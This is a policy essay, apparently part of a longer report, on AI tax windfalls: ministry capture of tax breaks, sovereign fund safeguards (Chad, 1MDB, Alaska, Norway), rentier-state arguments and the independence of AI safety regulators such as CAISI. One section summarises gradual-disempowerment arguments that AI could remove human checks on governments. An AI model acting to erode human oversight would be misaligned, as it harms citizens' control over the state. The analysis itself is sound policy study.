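*Power Fragmentation and the Resource Curse* (Arezki and Rota-Graziosi, 2026) models how such a ministry can cost the government money without any bribery. In the model, the finance minister wants to collect tax on profits and capital, while the mines minister counts only mining royalties. Suppose a tax break costs the treasury 10 but attracts investment that pays an extra 6 in royalties. The mines minister gains 6, but the government as a whole loses 4. In Ghana, a fifth of mining royalties goes into a fund that helps pay for the responsible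 ministry's planning and monitoring, which gives the ministry a direct interest in royalties.

Arezki and Rota-Graziosi then tested whether mines ministers grant larger tax breaks when they are close to the president or prime minister. They measured closeness by birthplace, using data from 2000 to 2024:

relative distance = mines minister's distance ÷ (mines minister's distance + finance minister's distance)

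If the mines minister was born 100 kilometres from the president's birthplace and the finance minister 300 kilometres away, the relative distance is 0.25. A lower relative distance suggests a more influential mines minister. Where it was lower, mining tax breaks cost more as a share of GDP and the government collected less tax overall. Both effects were largest about five years after the relative distance changed.

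The result is plausible but far from conclusive. Birthplace is a rough measure of influence. Tax breaks were also larger when the mines minister and the leader came from the same ethnic group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the test also required the finance minister to come from a different group. That stricter test is closer to the theory, which is about the relative power of the two ministers. A president who wants more mining might also appoint a trusted ally as mines minister and approve the tax breaks personally, in which case the minister's closeness to the president would not be the cause. The data cover only tax breaks whose cost a government has published, so the most secretive deals are missing.

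A technology or industry ministry that grants tax breaks to AI companies has a similar incentive, because it gets credit for a new data centre while the finance ministry loses the revenue. Birthplace probably matters less here than campaign donations, lobbying and officials' hopes of a job in the industry. Capture would also be harder to recognize than in mining. Data centre developers can build elsewhere, so a minister helping a friend may offer the same tax break as one competing for investment.

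Arezki and Rota-Graziosi recommend publishing the full cost of tax breaks. A government could also require the finance ministry's consent, name each company that benefits and set an expiry date. The finance ministry would then have to defend the cost alongside its other spending, and the legislature could compare that cost with the investment that followed.

### What each safeguard prevents

Governments have developed several standard protections for public funds. Each stops a particular kind of abuse.

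| Safeguard | What it prevents | How insiders can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| One treasury account for all revenue | Agencies spend money before it reaches the budget | Keep a state company's income outside the account |
| Deposit rules in law | Ministers skip saving whenever they prefer to spend | Borrow elsewhere, or change the law |
| Separate owner and manager | Ministers choose investments that help their friends | Appoint an obedient manager |
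| Published holdings | The fund hides loans to insiders or stakes in their companies | Hold assets that nobody outside can value |
| Outside audit | Managers report money that is not there | Replace the auditor |
| Legislative vote on withdrawals | A leader empties the fund alone | Control the majority |

A single account matters most where a state company collects the revenue. In February 2014 Lamido Sanusi, the governor of Nigeria's central bank, told legislators that the state oil company had failed to hand over $20 billion. The company denied it, and the president suspended Sanusi the same month. With one account, the treasury could have compared the company's earnings with its deposits. Deposit rules work best when they leave ministers little to decide, as with the ten-year formula in South Korea's Future Fund.

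In Norway, the finance ministry sets the fund's overall strategy, the central bank manages the investments, and parliament approves withdrawals through the budget. The fund also publishes its holdings. Angola's president put his son in charge of the country's fund in 2013, so formally separating owner and manager would have achieved little there.

The *Santiago Principles* bring many of these practices together. A group of countries with sovereign wealth funds agreed on the 24 principles in 2008, with help from the IMF. They call for a clear legal basis, public rules on deposits and withdrawals, managers who work independently of the owner, and yearly audited accounts. Legislators can use them as a checklist, but the principles are voluntary, funds assess their own compliance, and no outside body can punish a fund for ignoring them.

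The two models of capture imply different protections, which can conflict. If one finance minister has sole control of the money, ministries can no longer race each other to spend it, but the leader can more easily use it to stay in office. Letting more people spend it would weaken the leader but bring back the race among ministries. A better arrangement is to let only one authority release the money, while letting the legislature, auditors and the public see what it does and giving the legislature the power to stop it.

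### Chad's petroleum law

Chad had one of the strictest oil revenue laws in the world, but it lasted only a few years. The government passed it in 1999 because the World Bank would not help finance a pipeline to the coast of Cameroon without it. Royalties and dividends from the first oil fields went into an account in London. Ten percent was set aside for future generations. Of the rest, 80 percent was for priorities such as health, education and rural development, 5 percent was for the oil region, and 15 percent was for the general budget. A committee that included members of civil society had to approve the spending.

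The law had gaps from the start. It did not cover the $25 million bonus that oil companies paid on signing, and the government spent more than $4 million of that on weapons. It also left out the companies' income tax, which became a large source of revenue after oil prices rose. A law on AI revenue could fail in the same way if it covered only one tax, because companies and investors pay many kinds of tax.

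In December 2005, when the government was short of cash and fighting rebels, Chad's parliament abolished the fund for future generations. It also doubled the general budget's share to 30 percent and added security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans and blocked the London account, and President Idriss Déby threatened to stop oil production. Under a compromise in 2006, Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its budget on reducing poverty. The World Bank withdrew from the project in 2008, after Chad repaid its loans early.

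The World Bank could enforce the law only while Chad needed the bank's money. Oil made the government rich enough to do without the bank, so the protection weakened as the revenue grew. In the government's defence, a state under armed attack will probably spend on its army regardless of the law, so a rule with a limited exception for emergencies might have lasted longer.

### Malaysia's 1MDB

The Malaysian government set up the state investment company 1MDB in 2009 with a board, professional managers and international auditors. Insiders were able to steal from it without repealing any safeguards. According to the US Department of Justice, officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion between 2009 and 2015.

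Najib Razak was Malaysia's prime minister and finance minister, and he chaired 1MDB's board of advisers. The company's articles required his written approval for major investments and for appointing or removing directors, so the separation of owner and manager was only formal. In its first big deal, 1MDB was supposed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with an oil company, but $700 million of it went to an account controlled by Jho Low, a financier who had no official position at 1MDB. The chairman of the board resigned the following month.

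Most of 1MDB's money was borrowed, including $6.5 billion from bonds that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2012 and 2013. Rules on depositing and withdrawing public revenue would therefore not have covered this borrowing. The company had three audit firms in a few years, and its accounts showed more than $2 billion in a Cayman Islands investment that outsiders could not reliably value.

In July 2015 journalists reported that nearly $700 million had gone into Najib's personal bank accounts. He denied wrongdoing and said the money was a donation from Saudi Arabia. That month he replaced the attorney general, who was overseeing an investigation, and the government later classified the national auditor's report on 1MDB as an official secret. The domestic investigation restarted only after voters removed his coalition from power in 2018. Courts convicted him in 2020 over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary,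 and in 2025 over 1MDB itself.

### Can rules bind an unwilling government?

Critics can reasonably conclude from Chad and Malaysia that rules work only when governments are willing to obey them. A careful government would save without a rule, and one determined to get at the money can repeal the law or dismiss the auditor. Norway had independent courts, a free press and a professional civil service before it found oil, so its success does not prove that another country could get the same results by copying its fund.

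But a government is made up of people who want different things. In the example with two ministries, each takes money out because it expects the other to do the same. If a rule credibly stopped both, their money could earn 10 percent in the treasury instead of 2 percent elsewhere, so even ministers who care only about their own budgets could support the rule. It would also help a finance minister who wants to refuse a colleague's request but lacks the political strength to do it alone.

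Rules also make abuse easier to see and sometimes lead to penalties for it. Chad's parliament had to abolish the country's savings fund in public, and Chad lost access to World Bank loans for a time. In Malaysia, bank records and published accounts helped journalists and foreign investigators trace the money. This came too late to protect most of the money, and it depended on people Najib could not dismiss.

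Who enforces the safeguards therefore matters more than how many there are. A foreign lender loses its influence when a windfall makes its loans unnecessary, but domestic courts and voters keep theirs, although a leader may try to weaken them. California's reserve rules are in the state constitution, so legislators cannot repeal them without voters' approval, though they can suspend deposits in a budget emergency.

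Rules probably help most where governments usually obey the law but find a large windfall tempting, which is true of most governments with AI revenue today.

### Warning signs

An outsider can check for most of the following signs in budgets, company accounts and news reports. None of them proves wrongdoing, but several together would justify an investigation.

- The same politician appoints a fund's managers, approves its investments and oversees its accounts.
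- The fund publishes its accounts late or changes auditors repeatedly.
- A chairman, auditor or central banker leaves suddenly after questioning a payment.
- A state investment company starts borrowing heavily, especially if its debt does not appear in the budget.
- The fund holds large assets that have no market price, or describes them too vaguely for anyone to identify them.
- Companies report paying the government more than the treasury reports receiving.
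- Public employment jumps before an election while services stay the same.
- A ministry announces a tax break without naming the companies that benefit or estimating its cost.
- Legislators loosen the rules for withdrawals while revenue is still rising.

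## Keeping government answerable to citizens

Safeguards on public money work only if somebody can remove the people who break them, as voters did in Malaysia. Some political scientists argue that a windfall weakens voters too, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

### The rentier state

A *rentier state* is a country whose government relies largely on rent, usually from selling oil abroad, instead of on taxes from its own people. A government that depends on taxes needs people to earn taxable incomes, so it has a reason to pay for schools and roads. It also needs taxpayers to cooperate, and they can ask for something in return. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that demands for representation grew out of rulers' attempts to raise taxes. A government with enough oil revenue can avoid making concessions to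 taxpayers because it doesn't need their money.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) presents cases for and against the idea that governments are more accountable when they depend on taxes. Oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants, and Jordan's government faced more demands for representation after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts without creating much pressure for democracy.

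Ross then tested the argument on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how oil exports affected the score five years later, allowing for income, religion and the country's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points. Farm exports, which produce little rent, had no such effect.

The estimated damage was much larger in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if income per person was $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Ross saw no harm to democracy from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

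His evidence that taxes explain the pattern is weaker. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared within two or three years. If oil does harm democracy, most of the harm probably comes from other things, such as spending on patronage or the army.

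Haber and Menaldo objected to studies of this kind and found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. Ross's own data give them some support. He reports in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for fixed differences between countries.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. It found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before the 1970s. But since 1980, countries with little or no oil have moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments nationalized their oil or forced better terms on the foreign companies that had kept most of the rent. The dispute is still open, since *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent)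 finds no robust long-run effect of oil rent on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters whether companies or governments hold the rent from AI. Private companies hold most of it today, as they held most of the rent from oil before the 1970s. Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies would make the United States more like an oil state. None of this evidence shows what happens when a government replaces taxes on wages with taxes on companies, because Ross's measure counted both as taxes.

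### Governments funded by AI

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the rentier argument to AI. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and because they can threaten those institutions' hold on power. If AI did nearly all work, the first reason would disappear. The government would live on taxes from AI companies and would have no financial reason to fund schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

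Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state with sufficiently capable AI might not need the people or the other industries.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts less weight on tax and more on the other things people do for a state. Governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments cannot run a country without human workers, officials and soldiers. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can apply a harsh law leniently. If AI systems took over these jobs, governments would no longer face that restraint, and they could also use AI to predict and stop protests.

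This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each government would adopt AI because its rivals were doing so, and that elections might continue but matter less. People could even become richer, through a basic income or shares, while losing influence over how the economy and the state are run.

### Would voters lose their power?

Both accounts assume that human labour loses most of its economic value, which the oil argument does not need to assume. Present windfalls have not come with a loss on that scale. Taxes on labour still supply two-thirds of US federal revenue, and much of California's AI revenue is tax on the pay of engineers, whose labour has rarely been worth more. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60 percent for more than a century, and it remains far above zero despite a recent record low.

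Drago and Laine propose a test that a finance ministry could apply: the curse has taken hold when other countries' revenue begins to look like that of resource-rich states. They say that oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and that mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies.

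The test is useful as a warning, but it would give Norway and the Congo almost the same result. Norway is one of the world's best-governed countries, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Something other than the revenue mix must explain most of the difference. Norway's institutions were already strong when it found oil, and Drago and Laine themselves cite research showing that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere.

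Governments also spend money on voters who bring in little revenue. Retired people pay less tax than they did when they worked, and much of the spending on their health care will never raise government revenue. Democracies still spend heavily on pensions and hospitals because retired people vote. This is a strong objection to the idea that governments invest only in people who bring in revenue. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because every democracy so far has also depended on human officials and soldiers.

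Even some autocrats share rent when they fear their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource rent of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut deaths of young children from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of Oman and most Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

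A government can also tax AI companies and keep taxing people, as Norway taxes both its oil industry and its workers. But this works only while people have incomes to tax. If wages are 60 percent of GDP, a 25 percent tax on them raises 15 percent of GDP. If wages fell to 10 percent of GDP, the same tax would raise only 2.5 percent of GDP, and the government could no longer depend on it.

For now, governments with AI windfalls can avoid much of the rentier problem by keeping their ordinary taxes. They would need other protections only if labour lost most of its value, but those would be easier to create while workers still had bargaining power.

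### Alaska's fund and dividend

Paying citizens directly is one possible protection. It would give them an income that doesn't depend on work, and perhaps a reason to watch how the government uses the rest of the money. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982.

Alaskans voted to create the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976. At least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and similar payments must go into the fund's principal, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The law raises this to 50 percent for leases issued after 1979. Alaska's constitution allows the state to invest the principal but not spend it. Dividends, interest, rent and profits from selling investments go into an earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority vote.

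State law limits the yearly withdrawal to 5 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six budget years. For the 2027 budget year, in billions of dollars, that gives:

5% × (81.5 + 75.9 + 77.6 + 80.0 + 84.7) ÷ 5 = 4.0

Because of the averaging, the withdrawal is only about 4.3 percent of the fund's June 2026 value of $91.9 billion.

State law still has a separate formula for the dividend. It takes 21 percent of the fund's realized income over five years, which is about one average year's income, and gives half of that to residents in equal payments. The state followed this formula until 2016, when it faced severe budget shortfalls. Politicians have chosen the amount since then, and the Alaska Supreme Court has ruled that they need not follow the formula (Alaska Governor's Office, *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation*).

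The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend, which the state pays people for living there, had no significant effect on the share of people in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before the dividend began. Their explanation is that some people work less, but residents spend the dividend locally and so create demand for other workers. A payment of one or two thousand dollars is far too small to live on, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a dividend large enough to replace wages.

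### Dividends against public services

Alaska's legislators now divide the yearly withdrawal from the fund between dividends and services, so a larger dividend leaves less for the rest of the budget. The withdrawal supplies more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue. A $1,000 dividend costs roughly $680 million, according to a summary of a state legislator's talk published by Commonwealth North, an Alaskan policy forum.

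For the 2027 budget year, Alaska's governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed dividends costing $2.37 billion. That was nearly half the $4.77 billion for all state agencies, and it would have left a deficit of $1.54 billion, according to the Alaska Legislature's *UGF Short Fiscal Summary* (2026). A dividend of about $3,800 per person reached the House floor in April 2026, but it depended on taking nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. Three minority Republicans joined the majority to defeat it, Alaska Public Media reported in *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026).

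Residents eventually received $1,200. Mark Sabbatini of the Juneau Independent reports that this included a $200 energy payment, which the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices. The basic payment of $1,000 was the same as in 2025, when it was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, puts the dividend under the old formula at roughly $3,900 and the total withheld at about $1.8 billion. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends and quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who has called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". At least part of this claim holds, since a cut of $2,700 per person costs a family of four $10,800, which is 18 percent of a $60,000 income but only 3.6 percent of a $300,000 income. But poorer families may also lose most if the state pays for a larger dividend by cutting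 schools and health care.

Dunleavy wanted to end the yearly argument by writing into the constitution a formula that would spend half of the fund's yearly withdrawal on dividends, or about $2,900 per person at current values. A budget analyst quoted in Alaska Public Media's *Would Gov. Dunleavy’s fiscal plan solve Alaska’s long-running budget issues?* (2026) pointed out that this would reserve the state's steadiest income for dividends and leave services more dependent on the oil price. A government paying an AI dividend could make the same mistake if it promised citizens the steady return on its savings and relied on less steady capital gains tax revenue to pay teachers.

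Bill Walker, who was governor when the state abandoned the formula, proposed the opposite. While running for governor again in 2026, he suggested paying every eligible resident $10,000 and then ending the dividend (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). Using Commonwealth North's figure, this would cost about $6.8 billion. If the money came from the fund, the permitted withdrawal would eventually fall by $340 million a year, while the state would save $680 million a year on a $1,000 dividend. The state would be better off, but future residents would lose their dividends. Alaska elected another candidate, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, in November.

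### Paying cash and taxing it back

Norway uses its fund's return to provide public services and keep taxes lower than those services would otherwise require, rather than paying citizens a dividend. A government could instead pay the return to citizens in cash and then levy a tax to pay for the services.

Suppose a fund earns $1,000 per person in a country where the average income is $50,000 per person. The government can spend the $1,000 on services directly, or it can give everyone $1,000 and pay for the services with a 2 percent income tax, which raises the same amount. The services are identical, but the second approach leaves people who earn less than $50,000 with more money and people who earn more than that with less.

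| Income | Dividend | Income tax at 2% | Gain or loss compared with Norway's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $400 | +$600 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| $200,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | −$3,000 |

Paying citizens a cash dividend and taxing it back helps people on low incomes and forces legislators to ask for the money. To build a new ministry headquarters, they must defend a tax that people can see on their payslips, whereas few voters notice money that goes straight from a fund to a ministry. A government could tax back only part of the dividend, but it would then have to provide fewer services or find other revenue.

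The drawback is that the government has to collect a tax it could have avoided, and some people may work less or hide income because of it. Residents of an American state also owe federal tax on the dividend, so some of the money leaves the state, a loss that a national government doesn't face. Keithley denies that this loss makes dividend cuts cheaper for Alaskans than the alternatives.

Alaska has paid its dividend without taxing it back. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and the 4 percent summer sales tax that Dunleavy proposed in 2026 would have been its first general statewide tax since then, according to the Juneau Empire (2026). Norwegians get no cheque but pay substantial taxes. By the rentier argument, Norway's government has more reason to answer to its people than Alaska's, because a government that relies on taxes needs its citizens' money, and paying them a dividend doesn't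 create that need.

Taxing the dividend back would not fully solve this either. It would give citizens a reason to watch the budget, but the government still would not depend on their work, because the money came from the fund. If AI replaced most workers, people living on a dividend would be much more vulnerable to a cut than Alaskans with jobs. A legal right to the payment, or personal ownership of shares, would protect them better than an amount that legislators choose each year.

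### Do people defend the fund or the payment?

One purpose of the dividend was to give Alaskans a vested interest in the fund (Fortune, 2025). In a 1999 advisory referendum, more than 80 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget. People who receive a yearly cheque from a fund seem to notice when politicians want to spend its money.

The fund has also kept $63.1 billion of the $114.5 billion it had earned by the end of 2025 invested, while the other $51.4 billion went to dividends, services and other state uses. But this is weak evidence that the dividend made voters careful, because the constitution protects the principal whatever they want.

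Since 2016, many Alaskans have wanted larger dividends than the state can afford without raising taxes or using savings. The Alaska reporter James Brooks notes that since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. This resembles leaders handing out public jobs before elections, although a dividend goes to everyone, not only supporters. An opinion writer in the Juneau Independent sees some merit in Walker's complaint that candidates promise unaffordable dividends to win votes.

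Such demands can be rational for the people who make them. Suppose legislators take an additional $1.5 billion from the fund for dividends. Each resident gets about $2,200 immediately, but at a 5 percent withdrawal rate, the state has $75 million less to spend every year afterward, or about $110 per resident. Ignoring interest, a resident would take 20 years to lose as much as they gained, even if the whole loss came out of dividends. Anyone who expects to die or leave Alaska before then is better off taking the money.

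The state has also neglected a less visible protection for the fund. Each year, legislators are supposed to move enough money from the earnings reserve into the principal to make up for inflation. They approved no transfer for the 2026 budget year, when it should have been about $1.5 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is nearly three times the $535 million the fund received in new royalties. The money is still invested, but because it stayed in the earnings reserve, a simple majority of legislators can spend it. Few people are likely to protest about a missed transfer that does not change their next cheque.

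The fund's trustees want to merge the two accounts and put a limit on withdrawals in the constitution. Legislators would still divide each year's withdrawal between dividends and services, but they could not avoid that choice by withdrawing more. A government planning an AI dividend could adopt this arrangement from the start and pay citizens a fixed share of what the fund can safely provide. Citizens would then have a reason to oppose bad investments and missed deposits, because both would reduce their dividends.

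## Keeping AI safety oversight funded and independent

An AI dividend could turn citizens against safety rules that would reduce their payments. A government that depends on AI revenue has a similar reason to avoid such rules, even if it pays no dividend. A windfall could easily fund *safety governance*, the public bodies, rules and testing meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. But it also gives ministers more revenue to lose when a regulator slows a company down.

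### How a windfall can weaken oversight

Suppose a government considers requiring three months of testing before companies release a new AI model, and the delay would cost the companies $10 billion in profit. At a 21 percent tax rate, the treasury would lose $2.1 billion. The rule would lower the chance of a disaster, but that benefit appears nowhere in the budget. A finance minister who has already promised the $2.1 billion to hospitals has a strong motive to doubt that the rule is necessary.

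Investigators observed this kind of pressure in US offshore oil, but it is still mostly a prediction for AI. California, which has a lot of AI revenue at stake, has a mixed record. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025.

Governments also compete to host the AI industry. They already offer tax breaks for data centres, and may in future compete by weakening safety rules too. Competition over safety rules may be milder than tax competition, because a government can apply a safety rule to every model sold in its territory. A developer that moved from California to Texas could escape some Californian taxes, but would still have to follow a rule covering all models sold to Californians.

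Companies can also outbid regulators for staff. One speaker told a US House of Representatives hearing in 2010 that the US offshore oil regulator had trouble recruiting qualified engineers and inspectors. AI regulators will very likely have the same problem, because civil service salaries do not rise with AI companies' share prices.

When a boom ends, legislators may cut oversight along with everything else, though this too is a prediction. In offshore oil, the problem came earlier, when the regulator's budget failed to grow while the industry was booming.

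### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 to 2010, one agency of the US Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and enforced the safety rules. By 2010 it administered $13 billion of revenue a year, 95 percent of the department's total, according to a case study by the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). About 900 people handled offshore leasing, permits and enforcement.

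In April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and millions of barrels of oil spilled into the sea. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. The commission concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*).

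Congress had told MMS to develop offshore oil quickly while protecting workers and the environment, but had given it little guidance on how to balance these goals. The National Commission found that political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure often pushed the agency towards faster development. Companies persuaded politicians to shorten permit reviews and to delay or weaken safety rules.

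Under several administrations, for example, MMS tried to make each company run a documented system for managing safety, including the work of its contractors. The industry objected, and the agency adopted the rule only in September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also proposed collecting more data on accidents, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost them too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies were underreporting injuries.

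The number of producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. Over roughly the same period, the agency's budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation stayed flat or fell after adjusting for inflation. The government could easily have afforded more. The agency's total budget request for 2011 was about $350 million, less than 3 percent of the revenue it had been collecting. After the spill, the administration asked for another $100 million, and the agency's director hoped to hire 200 more inspectors, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

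The Interior Department moved MMS's revenue collection to a separate office in 2010, then divided the rest of the agency into a leasing bureau and a safety bureau in 2011. The commission's two chairmen thought the 2010 change did too little because the new divisions still reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. They wanted an independent safety agency within the department, led by a director with an engineering or technical background and a fixed term of five or six years. The agency's engineers would be on a pay scale like that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

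It is hard to tell how much of the failure came from putting revenue and safety in one agency. MMS was also short of money and expertise, and either shortage would have weakened even a fully independent regulator. Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that before the spill, politicians and the public had gradually come to favour oil production over drilling safety. If that shift was the main cause, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure from Congress.

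In July 2026 the Trump administration partly reversed the split. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* puts leasing and safety back in one bureau but leaves revenue collection outside it. The department argues that two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems, and that reviews attributed the disaster mainly to failures by companies, not to MMS's structure. The second argument is selective, because the commission blamed the companies but also found that the agency's mixed duties had made it less effective and easier to pressure.

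Former investigators have warned that merging the two offshore energy bureaus could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The administration also proposed cutting the bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. War had raised oil prices that year, so oversight can lose staff even when revenue has not fallen.

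### Norway's separate bodies

Norway separated these roles early. In 1972 its parliament gave the state's commercial interests to a new oil company, Statoil (now Equinor), and supervision to a new Petroleum Directorate, while parliament and the government set policy. The directorate's safety staff came to report to the labour ministry, and its resource managers to the petroleum ministry, according to Havtil's *Our history*. The minister responsible for producing more oil therefore did not oversee the safety inspectors.

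At first, Norway divided offshore safety inspections among too many agencies. One inspected lifeboats, another helicopter decks and another warning lights. In 1980 the floating accommodation platform Alexander L. Kielland capsized, killing 123 people. Five years later the government put the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate in charge of coordinating the inspections. In 2004 it turned the directorate's safety division into a separate agency, the Petroleum Safety Authority, now called Havtil.

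Independence did not make the new agency strict. Norway's Office of the Auditor General examined four cases, mainly from 2013 to 2017, and concluded that the agency trusted companies too much (*The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up*, 2019). Inspectors repeatedly found the same serious faults at Goliat, an Arctic platform run by the Italian company Eni, but the agency let production start in 2016 after Eni wrongly said it had fixed them. The agency did not order Eni to stop production until autumn 2017, the only time it used that power in the period, and it had never fined a company. The auditors chose high-risk cases, so their findings may not describe the agency's ordinary work. They also found that it generally handled accidents and workers' warnings well.

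Separating a regulator from revenue removes one reason for weak oversight, but inspectors may still lack the confidence to use their powers, or may too readily believe a company they deal with every week.

Thurber, Hults and Heller compared ten countries' oil industries in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* and concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating these roles. Separation worked in countries with both capable officials and strong political competition. Leaders without serious rivals often managed well with a single body, though this might not survive a change of leader. Where skilled officials were scarce, combining the roles could work better until the country had trained more of them. The hardest cases had strong political competition but weak administration. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*,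 gives Nigeria as an example.

The study compared how well countries developed their oil, not how many accidents they had, but its conditions still seem relevant to AI. Most places with large AI windfalls, such as California, South Korea and Taiwan, have capable officials and competitive elections, so separation should be feasible there. But few people know how to test the most advanced AI models. If a government spread its experts across several agencies, each agency might have too few to do the testing. It would do better to keep its testers together, as Norway eventually did with most safety work, and have them report to someone who is not responsible for promoting AI.

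The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. The National Commission's advice for offshore oil would apply to CAISI with little change. CAISI could stay in the department but have its own legal powers, a director with a fixed term, and salaries high enough to compete for engineers.

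### Owning AI companies and regulating them

Public shareholdings would give governments a second financial interest in AI companies, in addition to tax revenue. The table uses the earlier example of a testing rule that costs companies $10 billion in profit. Shareholders lose $7.9 billion after tax, and the government bears part of that loss in proportion to its shareholding.

| Government's shareholding | Lost tax, $ billion | Loss on shares, $ billion | Total loss, $ billion |
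|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 |
| 5 percent, as Altman reportedly offered | 2.10 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 50 percent, as Sanders proposes | 2.10 | 3.95 | 6.05 |

An article in the British magazine Prospect argues that a government with large holdings of AI shares would be reluctant to regulate those companies aggressively. It suggests that Sam Altman may see 5 percent of OpenAI as a low price for protection against rules that would slow the company down. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues similarly from the right that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail.

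The arithmetic suggests that a 5 percent stake would add only about a fifth to the conflict of interest that taxes already create, while a 50 percent stake would nearly triple it. Shares could still affect politics more than this suggests, because their price can fall on the day a minister announces a rule, while tax revenue falls later and for many reasons at once. Voters would notice the fall too if the shares paid every citizen a dividend.

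Supporters of public ownership can reply that owners get information and control. A regulator often sees only what a company must report, but a director can ask for internal test results and object to a release beforehand. Sanders's bill would use such directors to protect public safety.

Offshore oil is a partial precedent because the US government both owns the seabed and regulates the drilling. As owner, the Interior Department can write safety conditions into its leases. The National Commission wanted new leases to require companies to join a safety institute or accept expert audits, and to prove that they could contain a spill.

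A government also has more reason than a private shareholder to prevent a disaster, because it has to look after the victims. At the time of the spill, US law generally capped an oil company's liability for damages at $75 million, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules. The spill caused tens of billions of dollars in damage. BP waived the cap, but a smaller company might have gone bankrupt and left the public to pay.

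However, MMS already had an owner's powers over the seabed before 2010 and used them too little. In Norway, the state owns most of Equinor, yet the company failed to correct several faults that inspectors had reported. Equinor's own investigation of a serious drilling incident in 2016 found that financial concerns had taken precedence over safety. The inspectors were also lenient with Eni's platform, in which Equinor was only a partner, so state ownership probably doesn't explain their general reluctance to impose penalties. These cases show that owners can fail to use their control, but they don't show that ownership itself weakens regulators.

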